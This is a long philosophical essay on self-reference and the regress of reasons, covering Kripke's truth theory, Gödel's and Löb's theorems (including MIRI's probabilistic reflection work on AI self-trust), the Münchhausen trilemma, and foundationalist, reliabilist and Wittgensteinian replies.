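The construction faces what philosophers call the *revenge problem*. E never becomes true, so it seems right to conclude that E is not true. But "E is not true" *is* E, which has no value, so nobody can truly state this conclusion in Kripke's language. According to Song, Bas van Fraassen raised this problem in 1968 as "the strengthened liar". Kripke considered changing the language so that "true" is false of every sentence without a value. This makes E true, but "true" doesn't apply to it, so the word no longer covers all the true sentences.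 A word that covered them all would again belong to a richer language. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" was still present. He suggested that his language could represent English before philosophers start to reflect on how "true" works. This is plausible, but philosophers also use English for that reflection.

### Can a system vouch for itself?

A mathematical theory can express its own consistency, since "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" becomes a statement about numbers once each proof is assigned a number. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

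For a theory T, Gödel built a sentence G equivalent to "G is not provable in T". If T is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the key step is to carry out this reasoning inside T, which gives a proof in T of "If T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, and then it would be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem sets a more precise limit. To vouch for its proofs of some sentence A, a theory would have to prove "If A is provable in T, then A". Löb's theorem is that T can prove this *only* if it can prove A itself. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

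1. Suppose T proves "If A is provable in T, then A".
2. Add "not A" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves that A is not provable in T.
3. If A is not provable in T, then adding "not A" to T doesn't produce a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent.
5. If adding "not A" to T produces a contradiction, T already proves A.

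A theory can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can already prove S. This limit is less worrying than it sounds, because an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency. A theory's proof of its own consistency would thus be no more reassuring than any other method's confirmation of its own reliability. Mathematicians can also prove that arithmetic is consistent by working in a richer theory that defines arithmetical truth. There they can show that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so no proof ends in 0 = 1. This proof relies on stronger assumptions than arithmetic does, so somebody who doubts arithmetic has little reason to accept it.

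Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, adapt Gödel's argument to an AI system that judges whether programs always finish running. The system may answer "don't know", but it never gives a wrong answer. A program can be written to submit its own code to the system, then run for ever if the system answers that the program always finishes, and stop at once otherwise. Since the system makes no mistakes, it can't answer that the program always finishes. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this.

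Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted AI system can't reason at a human level, which they define as solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The proof is sound, but this definition makes "human level" a very demanding standard. The humans succeed only because they assume the system is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could write the same proof. People can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

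### Probabilities in place of truth

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a practical worry raised by Löb's theorem. Suppose an AI system will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's mathematical reasoning is trustworthy. A theory can prove this only about weaker theories, so each successor would apparently have to trust less mathematics than the system that built it.

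Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way around such limits in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They replaced the truth predicate with a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. P has to respect logic, so it assigns 1 to whatever the axioms imply and 0 to contradictions, but it can assign values in between to sentences the axioms leave open. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from MIRI, the AI safety institute that hosted the work, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

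Ideally P would describe itself exactly, so that the probability of a sentence lies between a and b if and only if P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. But this requirement leads to a contradiction like the liar paradox. Let G be equivalent to "The probability of G is less than 1". If the probability of G is less than 1, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it is, and therefore to G. If the probability of G is 1, P also gives probability 1 to the statement that it is less than 1, so by the requirement it is less than 1.

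The four researchers therefore kept only one direction: if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. In Yudkowsky's example of how this helps, H is a sentence equivalent to "The probability of H is less than 0.3".

- If the probability of H were more than 0.3, P would be certain of this, so it would give H probability 0.
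- If the probability of H were less than 0.3, P would be certain of this, so it would give H probability 1.
- So the probability of H must be exactly 0.3.

This last case causes no contradiction, because P does not assign probability 1 to the figure being exactly 0.3. It does assign probability 1 to the figure lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and to it lying in any narrower range around 0.3. But it assigns probability 0.3 to the figure being very slightly below 0.3, which is the probability it should assign to H.

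To show that such a function exists, the researchers took each candidate for P and considered all the functions that describe it correctly in this approximate sense. A fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that at least one candidate correctly describes itself in this sense, but the proof doesn't show how to calculate one. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that there is also a limit like Gödel's. P obeys the one-directional principle, but it can't give probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because that would lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the result had not yet solved the problem about successors.

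Giving a sentence probability 1 is also a weaker commitment than calling it true. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) raises the hope that a theory could give probability 1 to all its own theorems without conflicting with Gödel's results, because this wouldn't commit it to their truth.

The 2013 paper concludes that Tarski's theorem is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that reasoning about certainty demands. That seems too strong. H says that its own probability is less than 0.3, but its probability is exactly 0.3, so H is false. A truth predicate would have to classify H as false, whereas P assigns it 0.3. The language therefore still can't define truth for its own sentences, even though it can describe their probabilities almost perfectly.

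## Why must every chain of reasons go on for ever, circle back or stop?

A proof that arithmetic is consistent relies on assumptions stronger than arithmetic's own, and a doubter can ask what supports those. Ordinary beliefs can be questioned in the same way. A surveyor who believes that a bridge is 312 metres long can give as her reason that her tape read 312. If somebody asks why she trusts the tape, she can say that its maker has a good reputation, and they can ask why she believes that. She can go on giving new reasons for ever, repeat a reason she has already given, or stop. The Münchhausen trilemma is the claim that every chain of reasons goes on for ever, circles back or stops at something unsupported. Sceptics have used it to argue that no belief is justified.

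### The five modes of Agrippa

Sextus Empiricus, a doctor and Pyrrhonian sceptic, set out the argument in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* in about 200 CE. As a Pyrrhonian, he aimed to suspend judgement and hoped to find tranquillity that way. He credited five "modes", or patterns of argument, to "the later Sceptics". Historians attribute them to Agrippa, about whom they know almost nothing else.

- *Disagreement*: people hold conflicting views on the matter, and nobody has settled it.
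- *Regress*: whatever supports a claim needs support itself, and so on without end.
- *Relativity*: a thing appears a certain way to a particular observer in particular surroundings, which doesn't show how it really is.
- *Hypothesis*: to escape the regress, somebody assumes a starting point without arguing for it.
- *Circularity*: what is supposed to support a claim needs support from that same claim.

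Regress, hypothesis and circularity make up the trilemma. Disagreement and relativity give people grounds to ask for reasons in the first place. If another surveyor gets 309 metres, it is fair to ask why anyone should believe 312. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*, sceptics often began by collecting conflicting answers to a question. Scholars have found relativity an awkward fit with the other modes, though it may summarise an older set of ten, which dealt mostly with how things look to different observers.

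Sextus also showed how the modes combine. Suppose people dispute something they perceive. If nobody can settle the dispute, everyone should suspend judgement. If somebody offers to settle it with another perception, that perception needs support too, and a regress begins. If they appeal to reasoning instead, people dispute reasoning as well. Supporting one piece of reasoning with another starts a new regress, and supporting it with perception, he says, is circular. But it need not be circular, because the supporting perception can be a different one. A surveyor might support a tape reading with geometry, and support the geometry by observing that the corners of a cardboard triangle fit together along a straight line. That chain alternates between perception and reasoning without returning to its start. It doesn't escape the trilemma, though, because it still has to go on for ever, circle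 back later or stop.

He raised three objections to ending a chain of reasons with an assumption. First, anyone can assume the opposite with equal right. Second, if the assumption is true, assuming it without proof only makes it look suspicious, and if it is false, "the foundation of his argument will be rotten". Third, if assumptions are allowed, people might as well assume the conclusion and skip the argument.

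Aristotle had already objected that only someone who misunderstands proof would demand a proof of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Sextus may escape this objection, because his regress mode covers anything that makes something else credible. Smoke, for example, makes it credible that there is a fire without proving it, and a tape-measure reading similarly makes a length credible.

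### Fries, Popper and the evidence of the senses

In the early nineteenth century, Jakob Friedrich Fries, a German philosopher influenced by Kant, worked out a different trilemma, which doesn't include circular reasoning. It became well known through Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1935. As Popper tells it, scientists who don't want to accept statements dogmatically have to justify them. If only statements can justify statements, this leads to an infinite regress. To avoid both dogmatism and the regress, scientists seem to need *psychologism*, the view that perceptual experience can justify statements as well.

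On Popper's account, Fries chose psychologism, the view that experience gives people immediate knowledge, which justifies the knowledge they put into words. *J.F. Fries Philosophy of Science, the New Friesian School* explains that Fries also applied a similar idea to knowledge that doesn't come from the senses. Kant had tried to prove the basic principles of such knowledge, but Fries thought that nobody could prove them and that people could only bring them to light by using reason to reflect on itself.

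Popper denied that experience can justify even "Here is a glass of water". The words "glass" and "water" stand for things that behave in regular ways, so the statement goes beyond anything a person experiences at one moment. If the liquid caught fire when somebody held a match to it, it wasn't water, however it had looked. He concluded that scientists end their tests at simple statements about observable events, such as that a pointer is at rest in a certain place, which they *decide* to accept. He admitted that this involves a bit of everything Fries had listed, but thought each bit harmless:

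- Accepting a statement without further argument is dogmatic, but anyone who doubts the statement can test it again.
- Such tests could go on for ever, but nobody is using them to prove anything.
- Experience causes people to accept the statement, but it no more justifies the statement than thumping a table would.

Popper's comparison with thumping a table is unfair. Whether a person sees a pointer at rest normally depends on whether the pointer *is* at rest, while whether someone thumps a table does not. Popper was right that seeing the pointer doesn't guarantee that the statement is true, but it doesn't follow that seeing it gives the statement no support.

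### Albert and the Baron's hair

Hans Albert, a German follower of Popper, gave the trilemma its present name in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). Havlík (2025) quotes its central passage in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*. Albert argued that someone who demands a justification for everything must also demand one for whatever they offer as a justification. They must then follow an infinite regress, which nobody can carry out in practice; argue in a logical circle, which relies on statements that already needed justifying; or stop at some point. Stopping is always possible, but it arbitrarily suspends the demand for justification. Albert called it a form of dogmatism and compared it to ending a chain of causes by announcing that something caused itself.

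Albert dedicated the book to Popper, so Havlík finds it strange that Albert never discussed Popper's version. Albert's own version adds the circle and doesn't treat experience as a separate option. In his view, anyone who stops at the immediate evidence of the senses is still a dogmatist.

Baron Münchhausen, the hero of a series of tall stories, boasted that he had pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own pigtail. This can't work, because his hand pulls up on his hair as hard as his hair pulls down on his hand. He needs something outside the swamp to pull on. Similarly, someone who wants to justify all their beliefs at once has only their own beliefs to do it with. In the treatise Albert didn't say which of the Baron's adventures he had in mind, but in a 1982 book he used the swamp story to mock philosophers who hoped to find foundations that can't be doubted by reflecting on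 what makes argument possible. The story fits circular reasoning best. Someone who stops at an assumption instead treats it as secure without supporting it.

### The argument step by step

The sceptical argument has one premise about the shapes a chain of reasons can take and three about whether those shapes justify anything.

1. Take any belief, and trace a reason for it, a reason for that reason, and so on. The chain goes on for ever without repeating, returns to a belief already in it, or stops at a belief that no other belief supports.
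2. A chain that goes on for ever leaves the belief unjustified.
3. A chain that returns to a belief already in it leaves the belief unjustified.
4. A chain that stops leaves the belief unjustified.
5. So no belief is justified.

Premise 1 is a matter of logic. A chain of reasons stops if it reaches a belief, possibly the first, that has no further belief behind it. Otherwise it either returns to an earlier belief or goes on for ever. Most beliefs rest on several others, so the chains branch, as Havlík notes, but each branch still has to take one of these three forms. He also suggests that the trilemma is really a dilemma, since a circle is a regress that repeats. Popper's student W. W. Bartley likewise described the problem as a choice between infinite regress and dogmatism. Treating circles as a kind of regress doesn't weaken premise 1, but it hides a useful distinction, because circles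 and endless chains are defended by different people.

The replies therefore concern the other premises:

- *Infinitists* deny premise 2. They think a belief is justified if an endless, non-repeating series of reasons is available for it.
- *Coherentists* deny premise 3. They think beliefs are justified by supporting one another.
- *Foundationalists* deny premise 4. They think some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and support the rest.
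- Popper and Albert accept that no belief is justified, and deny that people need justified beliefs in order to be rational.

Refuting any one of premises 2, 3 and 4 would block the argument, but it wouldn't show that the surveyor's belief about the bridge is justified. For example, a coherentist who shows that some circles justify beliefs must also show that her beliefs form such a circle.

### Checking the tape

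Suppose the surveyor sends her tape, whose "metres" are a centimetre short, to a laboratory to be checked. The laboratory would find the error at once by comparing the tape with its laser instrument. But she can ask why she should trust the laser. The laboratory may answer that a national institute compared it with a better instrument, and she can ask about that one too. Each answer improves on the last, because better instruments make smaller errors. Nobody has an endless supply of better instruments, though, and after a few steps she reaches an institute that has nothing better to compare its equipment with.

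She might instead check two tapes against each other. If they disagree, she learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. If they agree, both may be right, or the same factory may have misprinted both in the same way, so that both give the same wrong length of 312 metres. Agreement is good evidence only if the tapes are unlikely to share a mistake, and she cannot learn whether that is so by comparing them.

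Or she can follow the chain to the definition of the metre. Since 1983 a metre has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. This looks like a good place to stop, because nobody could discover that this distance is not really a metre. Even Sextus's complaint that anyone can assume the opposite matters little here. If a rival called 99 centimetres a "metre", he would say that the bridge is 312 "metres" long and she would say about 309, but they would agree about its actual length.

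But the definition settles only what "metre" means, not whether her tape is accurate. Light takes about 1.04 millionths of a second to cross 312 metres, and about ten billionths of a second less to cross the real length of the bridge. Using the definition to catch the mistake requires a clock that can detect that difference, or an instrument that does the same job indirectly. Whoever uses the instrument has to trust it, correct for light travelling more slowly in air, and assume that the tape hasn't stretched since the test. Any of these beliefs could be false. So one branch of her chain ends at a definition, which can't be mistaken, while others end at her trust in equipment and in the people who look after it.

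Durieux, in *Knowing in the Teeth of the Diallelus*, follows the branches further for an imaginary experiment on bacteria. The result depends on knowing how to set up experiments and on probability theory, which in turn gets support from experiments with coins. It also depends on nobody having tampered with the laboratory's journals, and on the researchers not having dreamed the whole thing. Surveyors and biologists normally leave such matters out of their reports because their readers already believe them. This is sensible, but a sceptic will say it only shows where people stop asking for reasons.

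### Not certain, not justified, not true

People draw at least three conclusions from the trilemma: that nothing is certain, that nothing is justified, and that nothing is true. The argument supports some of these much better than others.

The trilemma works best as an argument against certainty. Wigand Siebel's review *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* points out that the principle Albert attacked demands perfect justification, not just sufficient justification. If "justify" in premises 2 to 4 means "guarantee", all three look plausible for beliefs about the world. Nobody can finish an endless check of instruments, two tapes can share a mistake, and an instrument that nobody has checked may be wrong. "I am in pain" may be an exception, because it seems certain to a person in pain although no other belief supports it. Albert would call this a dogma, but the lack of a further reason for a belief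 is not itself a reason to doubt it. The trilemma therefore makes a strong case that few beliefs are certain, and a weaker one that none are.

It takes much more to show that nothing is justified. If fallibilism is right, showing that the surveyor's tape *might* be wrong doesn't show that she is unreasonable to trust it. The sceptic has to show that endless chains, circles and stopping points provide no justification at all, not even the modest kind she has when she measures carefully with a tape from a good maker. The ancient sceptics wanted this stronger conclusion, and Sextus would not have been satisfied by an admission that knowledge is less than certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible, whereas the Pyrrhonians questioned whether it is rational to believe anything.

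The argument's premises are about reasons, so they have no bearing on whether the bridge is 312 metres long. A belief held for no reason can still be true, as the tourist's lucky guess was. The claim that nothing is true also contradicts itself, since if it were correct it would be true.

There is one way to get from justification to truth, which is to define truth by justification. If a statement is true only when people could justify it under ideal conditions, as Putnam once proposed, and people can't justify anything under any conditions, then no statement is true. By the T-schema, the bridge would then not be 312 metres long, or 309, or any other length. Someone who holds such a theory has a more urgent reason to find a mistake in premises 2 to 4 than a correspondence theorist, who doesn't define truth by justification.

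### Does the sceptic saw off the branch?

If no belief is justified, nobody is justified in believing that conclusion or the premises used to reach it. Since antiquity, critics have accused sceptics of refuting themselves in this way.

The usual reply is that sceptics needn't believe the premises. Their opponents, whom they called dogmatists, held that a claim needs support, and that a bare assumption or a circular argument doesn't provide it. The sceptic borrows these standards and shows the dogmatists that their own beliefs fail to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Ancient Skepticism* credits this reading of the five modes to Gisela Striker. It fits the Pyrrhonians' careful wording. Sextus has to mean that disputes are so far *undecided*, because if he called them undecidable he would be claiming knowledge himself. Aenesidemus, who revived Pyrrhonism in the first century BCE, said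 that the Pyrrhonian determines nothing, not even that he determines nothing.

This reply works, just as an accountant can show that a company's books don't balance by the company's own rules without approving of those rules. But it means the argument works only against people who accept its premises. Someone who never believed that every reason needs a further reason is given no reason to accept the conclusion. The self-refutation charge does show that nobody can consistently accept the conclusion and also hold that the premises are justified. Anyone who finds all four premises well supported therefore has to give one up, although the charge doesn't show which.

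Albert couldn't use the sceptic's reply, because he actually believed that people are fallible about everything. His contemporary Karl-Otto Apel objected that this principle leads to something like the liar paradox when applied to itself. Havlík reports that Albert said the objection had no basis. Albert was right. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction, but "Any belief might be mistaken" implies only that this belief might be mistaken too, and a belief that might be mistaken can still be true.

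### The problem of the criterion

Suppose the surveyor finds a box of old measuring tapes, only some of which are accurate. She could test them on something whose length she knows, but to know its length she needs an accurate tape. The *problem of the criterion* is the general version of her difficulty. People seem to need a reliable method to pick out truths, but they also seem to need some truths to find out which methods are reliable.

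Writers often conflate the problem of the criterion with the trilemma. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Worley (2021) asks how somebody who has used a ruler knows that the ruler is accurate, and treats the answer as the start of an infinite regress. Abram Demski objected in a comment that the essay mixes several questions, including whether anything is certain, how people actually come to know things, and what they *should* count as knowledge. Another is whether justification can avoid circles, endless chains and unsupported beliefs all at once, which Demski says no mathematical structure can do.

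Demski is right to separate the trilemma from the problem of the criterion. The trilemma starts from a single belief and concerns the structure of the support behind it. The problem of the criterion arises before anyone has agreed which beliefs or methods to trust. A foundationalist could convince everybody that chains of reasons may stop and still have to say which beliefs they may stop at. Someone with a complete list of reliable methods would have solved the problem of the criterion, but a sceptic could still ask what supports the list.

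Durieux uses the old name "diallelus" for a strict version of the problem, in which people can learn something from a source through some channel only if they already know that both are reliable. If that were so, a child couldn't learn that it was raining by looking out of the window until she knew that her eyes were reliable. Process reliabilists reject this requirement and hold that her eyes need only be reliable, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

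The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished "methodists", who begin with a method and accept whatever passes it, from "particularists", who begin with particular things they take themselves to know and judge methods by those. Particularism is the natural choice for the surveyor with her box of tapes. She knows without measuring that she is taller than her boots, so she can throw out any tape that gives the opposite result. But this removes only the worst tapes, and she has no proof to offer someone who seriously doubts that she is taller.

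## Can a chain of reasons stop without being arbitrary?

Foundationalists call a belief *basic* if it is justified without support from other beliefs. Aristotle argued for basic beliefs by elimination. If some beliefs are justified, and neither endless chains of reasons nor circular ones can justify anything, then some chains must end in basic beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, almost all philosophers once accepted some version of foundationalism.

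Aristotle's argument doesn't explain how any belief could be basic. To answer Sextus's complaint that anyone can assume the opposite, a foundationalist has to say what a basic belief has that a bare assertion lacks.

### Certain foundations

Suppose the surveyor walks home at night and sees what looks like a red light on the bridge. Her belief that there is a red light there could be false, because a white lamp might be shining through red plastic, or she might be dreaming. "I seem to see a red light" looks much safer, since it would be true in both cases.

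Strong foundationalists count a belief as basic only if it is as secure as this one. The most famous of them is Descartes, who in 1641 set aside everything he could find a reason to doubt, even if the only reason was that a powerful demon might be deceiving him. He was left with his own existence and the contents of his mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* lists three kinds of security that strong foundationalists have claimed for such beliefs. A belief is infallible if it can't be false, indubitable if nobody can doubt it, and incorrigible if no further information could undermine it. An infallible belief would give Sextus a good answer, since anyone who assumed the opposite would be wrong.

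The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that foundations have to be certain. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance relies on further information, such as a pressure reading. If the reading is only probable, it needs support from something else, and Lewis thought that none of these claims would be acceptable unless the series ended in a certainty. His opponents reply that some claims may be probable in their own right. Lewis's argument assumes that this is impossible, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

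Even if "I seem to see a red light" is certain, it doesn't follow that there is a red light on the bridge. Descartes tried to close this gap by proving that a good God exists, who would not let our clearest ideas mislead us, but few philosophers now accept the proof. In the twentieth century, phenomenalists tried to translate statements about physical things into statements about sensations, but nobody ever completed such a translation. "There is a red light on the bridge" would mean something like "Anyone who looked at the bridge would seem to see a red light". But a colour-blind person might not, and someone in thick fog would not. To exclude these cases, the translation has to mention eyes and fog, which are physical things, so statements about them need translating too.

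Some philosophers also doubt that these beliefs are certain. David Armstrong argued that being in pain and being aware of it are distinct, so one could occur without the other. As an intense pain slowly fades, a person may briefly still think it hurts after it has stopped. In 2000, Timothy Williamson made an argument about states that change gradually. If the light on the bridge turned from red to orange in tiny steps, the surveyor would at some point be unable to tell whether it still seemed red to her. Perhaps she couldn't be wrong about a bright, steady red, but if only beliefs like that are certain, the strong foundationalist has even fewer to build on.

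### Foundations that can be overturned

In the 1970s William Alston and others pointed out that stopping a regress doesn't require certainty. A belief can stop the regress if something other than another belief justifies it well enough, even if the belief might be false and later evidence might overturn it. On this view, called *modest* foundationalism, a surveyor can hold "There is a red light on the bridge" as a basic belief, without inferring it from a belief about how things seem to her.

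If no other belief justifies this one, it is natural to say that her experience of seeing the light does. A well-known argument, which philosophers call the *Sellarsian dilemma*, is meant to show that this is impossible:

- Perhaps the experience doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. The scent of a field of flowers may be like this for someone who has never learned what causes it. An experience that says nothing about the world can't be a reason to believe one thing about it rather than another.
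- Perhaps the experience does represent the world as being a certain way, for instance as containing a red light. Then it may be wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal. The surveyor therefore needs a reason to trust her experience, just as she would need a reason to trust a belief with the same content.

Either way, the experience can't be where the chain stops.

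The argument takes its name from Wilfrid Sellars, who in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) attacked what he called "the Myth of the Given". He began with philosophers who thought that all knowledge of the world rests on sensations. They were inclined to accept three claims:

1. Having a sensation of red involves knowing, without inference, that something is red.
2. Nobody has to learn to have sensations.
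3. People do have to learn to know that something is red, because this involves classifying it.

These can't all be true. If having a sensation involves knowledge, and that knowledge takes learning, then having the sensation takes learning too. Sellars thought philosophers had confused sensations, which a baby can have, with observations, which can serve as evidence. Giving up the first claim separates the two, but then a sensation isn't by itself knowledge.

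Sellars also thought that an observation report expresses knowledge only if the speaker recognises its authority. Suppose somebody says "This is green" when, and only when, something green is in front of them in good light. Other people can treat the remark as a sign of something green, much as they treat a thermometer reading as a sign of the temperature. But to recognise the remark's authority, the speaker must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things. On this view, an observation can be free of inference and still depend on general knowledge. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars was attacking only the traditional view that experience gives knowledge which presupposes no other knowledge of the world.

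Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, complained that Sellars laid down this requirement without supporting it. He also thought that critics of basic beliefs often confuse what a person needs in order to *have* a belief with what justifies it. The surveyor couldn't believe that the light is red without having learned a good deal about colours, but that learning needn't be part of what justifies her belief. Similarly, she needs vocal cords to ask for tea, but they don't justify her request. This defeats the argument from learning, but it doesn't show that Sellars's requirement is wrong, and others have tried to argue for it.

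### A reason to think the foundation true

One of them was Laurence BonJour. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, started from the purpose of justification. People want justified beliefs because they want true ones, so whatever feature makes a belief basic must also make it likely to be true. Call this feature F. In the surveyor's case, F might be "formed by looking at a nearby light in clear air". There is then an argument for her belief:

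1. This belief has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are very likely to be true.
3. So this belief is very likely to be true.

BonJour held that the surveyor must be justified in believing the premises, even if they are true. Otherwise she would be irresponsible to accept the conclusion. At least one premise is a claim about the world that she can't establish by pure thought. Her belief about the light therefore depends on another belief about the world, so it isn't basic.

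A foundationalist might say that she grasps the fact directly, through something more primitive than belief. BonJour replied with a version of the dilemma. If this grasp involves taking something to be so, it needs justification, and if it doesn't, it can't provide any. He thought inventing a state that provides justification without needing it would be cheating. He wrote that one could end a regress of causes the same way, with "semi-events" that cause other events but need no causes themselves.

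Howard-Snyder (1998), in *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument' and the Doctrine of the Given*, applies BonJour's requirement to the beliefs that are supposed to meet it. To be justified in believing that there is a red light, the surveyor must be justified in believing that this belief has F. She must then be justified in believing that this second belief has F, and so on. By about the fourth step, hardly anyone can grasp the belief required. If the requirement were right, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including the requirement itself. BonJour could restrict it to basic beliefs, but he had no independent reason to, since he derived it from what responsible believing requires in general.

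This objection works against BonJour, who was not a sceptic, although a sceptic could welcome the result.

Howard-Snyder also rejects the half of the dilemma that says an experience with content needs a justification. Imagining life as a monk has content, but nobody asks the person imagining it for a justification. Beliefs need justification because holding one commits a person to its truth. Visual experience involves no such commitment, since a person who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees the lines as unequal and makes no mistake. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why seeing a red light is a reason to believe in one when imagining it isn't. Philosophers who hold that experience can justify belief usually add that seeing, unlike imagining, presents its content as true. BonJour himself later defended a kind of foundationalism on which having an experience includes being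 aware of its content.

### Justified until something counts against it

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, holds that if it looks to the surveyor as if there is a light ahead, that alone gives her some justification for believing there is one. She doesn't need to reason from the premise that she is having a certain experience, or to have prior evidence that her eyes work. Pryor calls this view dogmatism.

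The justification holds by default, and ordinary evidence can defeat it. A colleague might tell her that the lamp is white and its cover red, or she might learn that her eyedrops tint everything she sees. The mere possibility of a deceiving demon isn't such evidence. For Pryor, experience by itself can justify the belief that there is a light ahead, but not the belief that a car is a Honda Accord, because that also depends on knowing what such cars look like.

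Pryor separates being justified from being able to show it, and quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it. He aims to show the rest of us that we needn't accept the sceptics' premises, in particular the premise that we must have a reason to rule out deception *before* experience can justify anything. He doesn't claim to refute sceptics using only premises they accept.

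In *The Limits of Experience*, Kriegel asks why the way an experience feels should suggest that a belief is true. He concludes that people also need justified background beliefs about what their experiences indicate, which brings back something like BonJour's requirement. Pryor relies mainly on how natural it is to say "I can simply see that there are hands". That is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't explain how experience is connected with truth.

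### Reliable processes

Reliabilism makes that connection directly. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, as Doğan (2004) summarises it in *Justification and Reliability*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it and no other reliable process undermines it. Sight in good light is presumably reliable, while wishful thinking is not. The surveyor doesn't need to know that her sight is reliable, so her chain of reasons can stop at what she sees.

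BonJour thought this merely exempted some beliefs from a requirement that applies to all the others. But Goldman's theory applies the same standard to every belief, since inference is also a process that can be reliable or unreliable. BonJour added that without his requirement, every true belief would count as justified. But on Goldman's theory a lucky guess is unjustified even when it is true, because it comes from an unreliable process.

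His comparison with a thermometer is more troubling. An observer who knows that a thermometer is accurate can learn the temperature from it, but the thermometer itself has no reasons. On the reliabilist view, a person could be in much the same position, with beliefs that are nearly always true and no idea why. Reliabilists deny that being justified requires having a reason one could offer. They also deny that two people with the same experiences and memories must be equally justified. If a demon had deceived one of them all her life, her beliefs about lights would come from an unreliable process and so be unjustified, even though she had been just as careful as the other. Many critics find that unfair.

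The sceptic gets only the conditional answer that beliefs based on sight are justified if sight is reliable. This blocks the trilemma but doesn't show anyone that their own beliefs are justified.

### What checking takes for granted

Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last year and a half of his life, examines how people check things. A surveyor who compares two tapes doesn't also check that they go on existing when she looks away. Doubting this wouldn't make her more careful, because she could then learn nothing from comparing tapes. Wittgenstein compared such commitments to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." His examples include the belief that the earth existed long before he was born.

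Unlike Descartes's foundations, hinges needn't be infallible, and people don't usually infer other beliefs from them or notice them at all. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had been to the moon, but the first landing took place in 1969, the year his editors published the notes.

Whether this answers the sceptic depends on what the sceptic wants. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone who was certain of no facts couldn't be certain what their own words meant, so a doubt about everything at once may not be a clear doubt. This is a good reply to anyone who presents total doubt as a stricter form of ordinary checking. But Wittgenstein also wrote that well-founded belief rests on belief that is not founded, and Sextus could have said the same. Having to trust some beliefs before we can investigate anything doesn't make those beliefs true.

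*The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright, 2007) explores the possibility that people might be rationally entitled to accept what their inquiries presuppose, even without evidence for it. Unlike Pryor, Wright thinks experience justifies beliefs only with the help of such presuppositions. The entitlement would explain why relying on them isn't irrational. It is less clear whether the entitlement gives anyone a reason to think the presuppositions are *true*, which BonJour said justification must do.

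### Trusting memory

Suppose the surveyor believes her tape read 312 this morning because she remembers it, while a colleague believes it read 309 because he read that in his horoscope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* uses a similar contrast, and most people would agree that memory is a better reason than a horoscope. But if she looks for a reason to trust her memory, she will probably cite the many times it has been right, which she also has to remember. Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened.

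A strong foundationalist can stop at "I seem to remember that the tape read 312". This is more than a bare assertion because it is hard to see how she could be wrong. But it is equally certain that the colleague seems to remember reading his horoscope, and neither fact shows what the tape read. A long proof that memory is trustworthy wouldn't help much, since she would be relying on her memory of the early steps by the time she reached the end.

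If observing something green requires knowing that one's reports are reliable, it seems nobody could make a first observation. Sellars replied that a person needs this knowledge only at the time of the present observation, and can use memories of earlier cases as evidence for it, even if those cases didn't count as knowledge when they happened. This solves the puzzle of how observation could begin, but doesn't explain why the person should trust those memories.

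Modest foundationalists can treat memory as Pryor treats sight. Seeming to remember the reading gives the surveyor some justification by default, which she would lose if a photograph showed the tape at 309. The colleague has no apparent memory of 309, so he can't claim the same default justification. Foundationalists disagree about how strong this justification has to be. Some think each memory needs only a little, because memories that agree can strengthen one another. James van Cleve, who defends a moderate foundationalism in *Why Coherence Is Not Enough*, replies, following Russell, that one fact makes another probable only given a general rule connecting them. The surveyor's note of "312" supports her memory only if people usually write down what they read, and she knows that partly from memory. So memory must provide more than slight justification before agreement can add to it.

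For a reliabilist, the difference between the surveyor and her colleague is that memory is usually accurate about such things and horoscopes aren't. This answers Sextus directly, since the two starting points are not equally good even if nobody can prove it. It also means that if people turned out to remember numbers poorly after a few hours, her belief would be unjustified however vivid her memory was.

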